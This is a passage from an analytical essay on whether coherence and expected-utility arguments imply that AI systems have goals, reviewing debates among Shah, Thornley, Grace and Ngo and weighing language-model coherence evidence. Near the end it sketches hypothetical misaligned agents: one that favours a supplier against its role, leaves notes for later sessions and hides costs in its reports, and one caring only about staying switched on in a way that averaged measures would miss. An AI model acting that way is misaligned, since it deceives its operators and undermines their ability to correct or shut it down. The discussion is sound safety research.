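Rohin Shah replied in the comments with a short theorem. If an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can profit by taking it through a series of switches back to where it started, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but said that it establishes too little. The woman prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone and can't rank either against the album. Her preferences contain no cycle, but no utility function represents them, because the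 album would need the same number as the egg and also the same number as the egg with a dollar.

Bales also finds a gap in the argument for continuity. A system that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This may be unwise, but each payment lowers the risk of disaster, so the system does not face a guaranteed loss.

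The argument against cyclic preferences holds for agents that trade and care about what they lose, but it does not extend to every requirement of expected utility theory.

### Does maximizing a utility function mean having goals?

Shah's objection would apply even if every capable system maximized expected utility. Any system maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever action it would take given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to every other action. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function like this, and so does a program that always takes the option labelled "A". If every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, knowing that a system maximizes one doesn't help us tell whether it has goals.

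Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this freedom with a trip to Paris. A traveller who pays to fly there and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money. The airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

She would count as exploited if her preferences could only be about the state of the world at one moment. Shah accepts that the theory is more informative about systems whose preferences take this form, but he thinks coherence alone gives no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences do. He thinks there are plausible arguments that future systems will be goal-directed, but these arguments depend on how people build the systems. For example, a developer who rewards a system for the state it reaches at the end of a task will penalize strategies that go in circles. This argument is based on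 training and would hold without any coherence theorem.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity may be one such connection. The twitching robot's utility function has to list every twitch, so it is no shorter than a complete record of the robot's behaviour. "Win at chess" is only three words long, yet it helps to predict moves in new positions. A short utility function that predicts new behaviour is better evidence of a goal than one that an observer wrote to fit past behaviour. It is still not proof, since ranking cities by population also follows a short rule and need not reflect a goal.

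### Coherence as a pressure towards goals

Grace accepts that coherence doesn't logically imply goals, but she argues that it can still make them more likely. She also argues that a system's behaviour can look coherent from outside yet conflict with its actual preferences. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave.

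An observer could invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence. But if the program in fact prefers more gym access and more money, and weighs them inconsistently from one choice to the next, its preference for money gives it a reason to change. Grace describes three ways such pressure could act: the system might reform itself, its makers might correct it, or more coherent systems might outcompete it.

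She expects these changes to make systems more goal-directed on average. A reformed system will probably resemble the old one with fewer conflicts. It will waste less effort working against itself, so it will move the world further in some direction. By contrast, a company that replaces its chief executive every few months, each time with someone who has different plans, achieves little of what any of them wanted.

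A mathematical result from another setting shows how training can exert pressure of this kind. In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2026) study a flaw they call "incoherence", which appears when developers turn a sequence-predicting model into an agent just by conditioning it on a goal. They prove that retraining such a model on its own actions with reinforcement learning reduces the flaw and increases the model's reward. This flaw is different from inconsistency between preferences, and the developers supply the goal.

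Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, and that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

In the comments on Grace's essay, Richard Ngo objected that she doesn't define the internal preferences on which her argument depends. He compared utility to a video game character's health points, which have a clear meaning within the game and some connection to real health. But a surgeon who designed an artificial liver to have the most health points would be using the wrong concept. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would still be a great advance to prove that doctors should ration care by something like health points. Ngo agreed that such a proof could help doctors set priorities, but not understand a liver.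 Similarly, utilities might summarize a system's choices without explaining what inside it produces them.

In his answer, Shah accepted that coherence could turn a system that weakly has goals into one that strongly has them, though he didn't know how powerful the effect would be. He doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals. He thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything. Grace said she had taken the coherence arguments to concern only the step from weak goals to strong ones.

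### What the language-model trend contributes

The argument predicts that more capable systems will look more coherent, and larger language models generally do. But the prediction is based on the losses that incoherent systems suffer, and a model with cyclic preferences among a horse, a kayak and a storage account loses nothing, because it never receives any of them. Larger models could look more coherent because they answer questions more accurately, without any pressure from exploitation.

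The trend partly answers Shah's objection. His universal utility function is empty because an observer writes it after seeing the behaviour, whereas fitted utilities predict held-out choices. A model that always answered "A" would maximize one of Shah's functions, but its pooled answers would show indifference between all the outcomes. The measured coherence is therefore evidence about how models respond to content, though it doesn't show whether they want an outcome or only judge it to be better.

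Thornley's objection is harder to test with these data because a forced choice gives the same 50–50 result for indifference and for a preferential gap. Improving one option slightly, as in the ladders that Ajavi and colleagues used, can distinguish the two. If a model is indifferent between ten minutes of happiness and an alligator's life, a little more happiness should settle the choice, but if it has a gap, the happiness option's win rate should stay near one half for several steps. A flat curve like this passes Ajavi and colleagues' main test, so a model could score highly even though its preferences are too incomplete for a utility function to represent.

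A questionnaire also doesn't test whether a model can be exploited. Researchers could test this by giving a model a budget it needs for a later task, then offering it a series of swaps. If larger models lost less of their budgets to circular offers, that would bear directly on whether capable systems avoid exploitation. The researchers would still have to check how the models avoided losses, because a model might follow Thornley's policy or refuse to trade.

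The trend matters to Grace's argument only if the models already have weak goals, in which case it could be a sign that those goals are becoming stronger. It cannot justify the step Shah doubts, from coherence to goal-directedness, because a system with no goals can also become more coherent.

### How far the trend should change anyone's mind

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone starts with a 25% belief that larger models have firmer goals. She thinks there is a 0.9 probability that measured coherence would rise with size if they do, and a 0.8 probability that it would rise anyway because larger models make fewer errors. These numbers are invented, as are all the others in this calculation. By Bayes' theorem, her belief after seeing the trend should be

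(0.25 × 0.9)/(0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 0.225/0.825 ≈ 0.27

The trend raises her belief by only two percentage points because she would expect it under either reading. A result she would expect under only one of them would change her belief much more.

| Result | Probability if goals become firmer | Probability if they do not | A 25% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence rises with size | 0.9 | 0.8 | 27% |
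| Coherence does not rise with size | 0.1 | 0.2 | 14% |
| Larger models work harder for outcomes they rank highly, and smaller ones do not | 0.6 | 0.1 | 67% |
| No such difference in effort appears | 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% |

The second row shows that the trend could have counted against the goal reading. If coherence had stayed level, her belief in that reading would have fallen by about eleven points. But the competence reading also predicted that coherence would grow, so the growth gives the goal reading little support.

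Greater decisiveness, fewer cycles and better-fitting utilities are overlapping results, so she would also overstate the evidence by counting them separately. If she treated them as three independent results, each with the same likelihoods, her belief would rise too far, to 32%.

The answer also depends on the likelihoods. Someone who thought that fewer errors would produce the trend only half the time would move from 25% to 37.5%. To defend that assumption, she would have to explain why better reading and comparison so often fail to make answers more consistent. This would be difficult, because switching on reasoning improved consistency in most of the models that Ajavi and colleagues tested.

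### From a ranking to the goals that risk arguments concern

According to Thornley, writers who use the coherence argument usually also suggest that utility maximizers will seek power and resources and resist shutdown. A model that ranks horses and kayaks consistently would need at least three further properties to behave this way.

To reflect a goal, the ranking would have to be stable across contexts. A system that ranks one outcome highest as a coding assistant and another as a travel agent can't work steadily towards either. GPT-4o's utilities stayed stable when the questions were reworded, but Llama 3.3 70B's ranking changed depending on which politician it played.

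The system would also need goals that concern outcomes beyond the conversation. A model can aim to give an answer that its user would approve of or its training would reward, and this aim is complete once it has answered. It gives the model no reason to protect itself or gather resources for later. An aim such as keeping pandas alive does, because it is never complete. Questionnaires rarely separate the two aims, since the answer that expresses concern for pandas is usually also the one that people approve of. To separate them, researchers would need cases in which the approved answer makes an outcome such as the pandas' survival less likely and the model correctly predicts this.

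Finally, the ranking would have to guide what models do. It seems to guide their advice and some of their choices, but Zhou and Ackerman found no clear effect on the quality of the models' work.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to order supplies, and the agent ranks one supplier above the rest. If it only says so when asked, the ranking is harmless. The company should worry if the agent favours that supplier whatever role its instructions give it, leaves notes so that later sessions will do the same, and words its reports to hide the extra cost. The agent's answers to a questionnaire could be equally coherent in both cases.

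### Mistakes in both directions

The competence reading explains the trend without giving models goals of their own, but it still leaves reason for concern. A system that makes fewer errors is better at pursuing whatever goal it has, whether a user assigned it or the system acquired it in training. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the plan about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time, so a harmful plan becomes more than twice as likely to work even though the agent's goal is no firmer.

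The small networks in Hägele and colleagues' study seem to have learned a harmless objective before they could pursue it reliably. If a system learned a harmful objective in the same way, its early failures would make it look safer than it was. Growing competence would then matter for safety even if competence alone explained the whole trend.

Conversely, preference cycles don't prove that a system has no goals. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple has strong goals that cancel out for now, and their car will move once they agree.

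A system may also care about very little. A chess program pursues checkmate in every game, but it has no ranking of horses and kayaks and would do no better than chance on a questionnaire about them. An imaginary system might care only about whether it stays switched on. Suppose that 10 of the 500 outcomes in a study bear on this, and that the system ranks those ten firmly above all the others and in a fixed order, but otherwise chooses at random. About 94% of random sets of three contain none of the ten, and a quarter of those sets will produce a cycle. The cycle rate is therefore about 23.5%, compared with 25% for a system that always chooses at random. Even someone who knew the system's ranking perfectly could predict only about 52% of its choices.

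This system would look almost random by the usual measures, even though its one goal is the kind that worries people about advanced AI. To find this goal, researchers would have to examine the choices about shutdown separately instead of averaging over all 500 outcomes.
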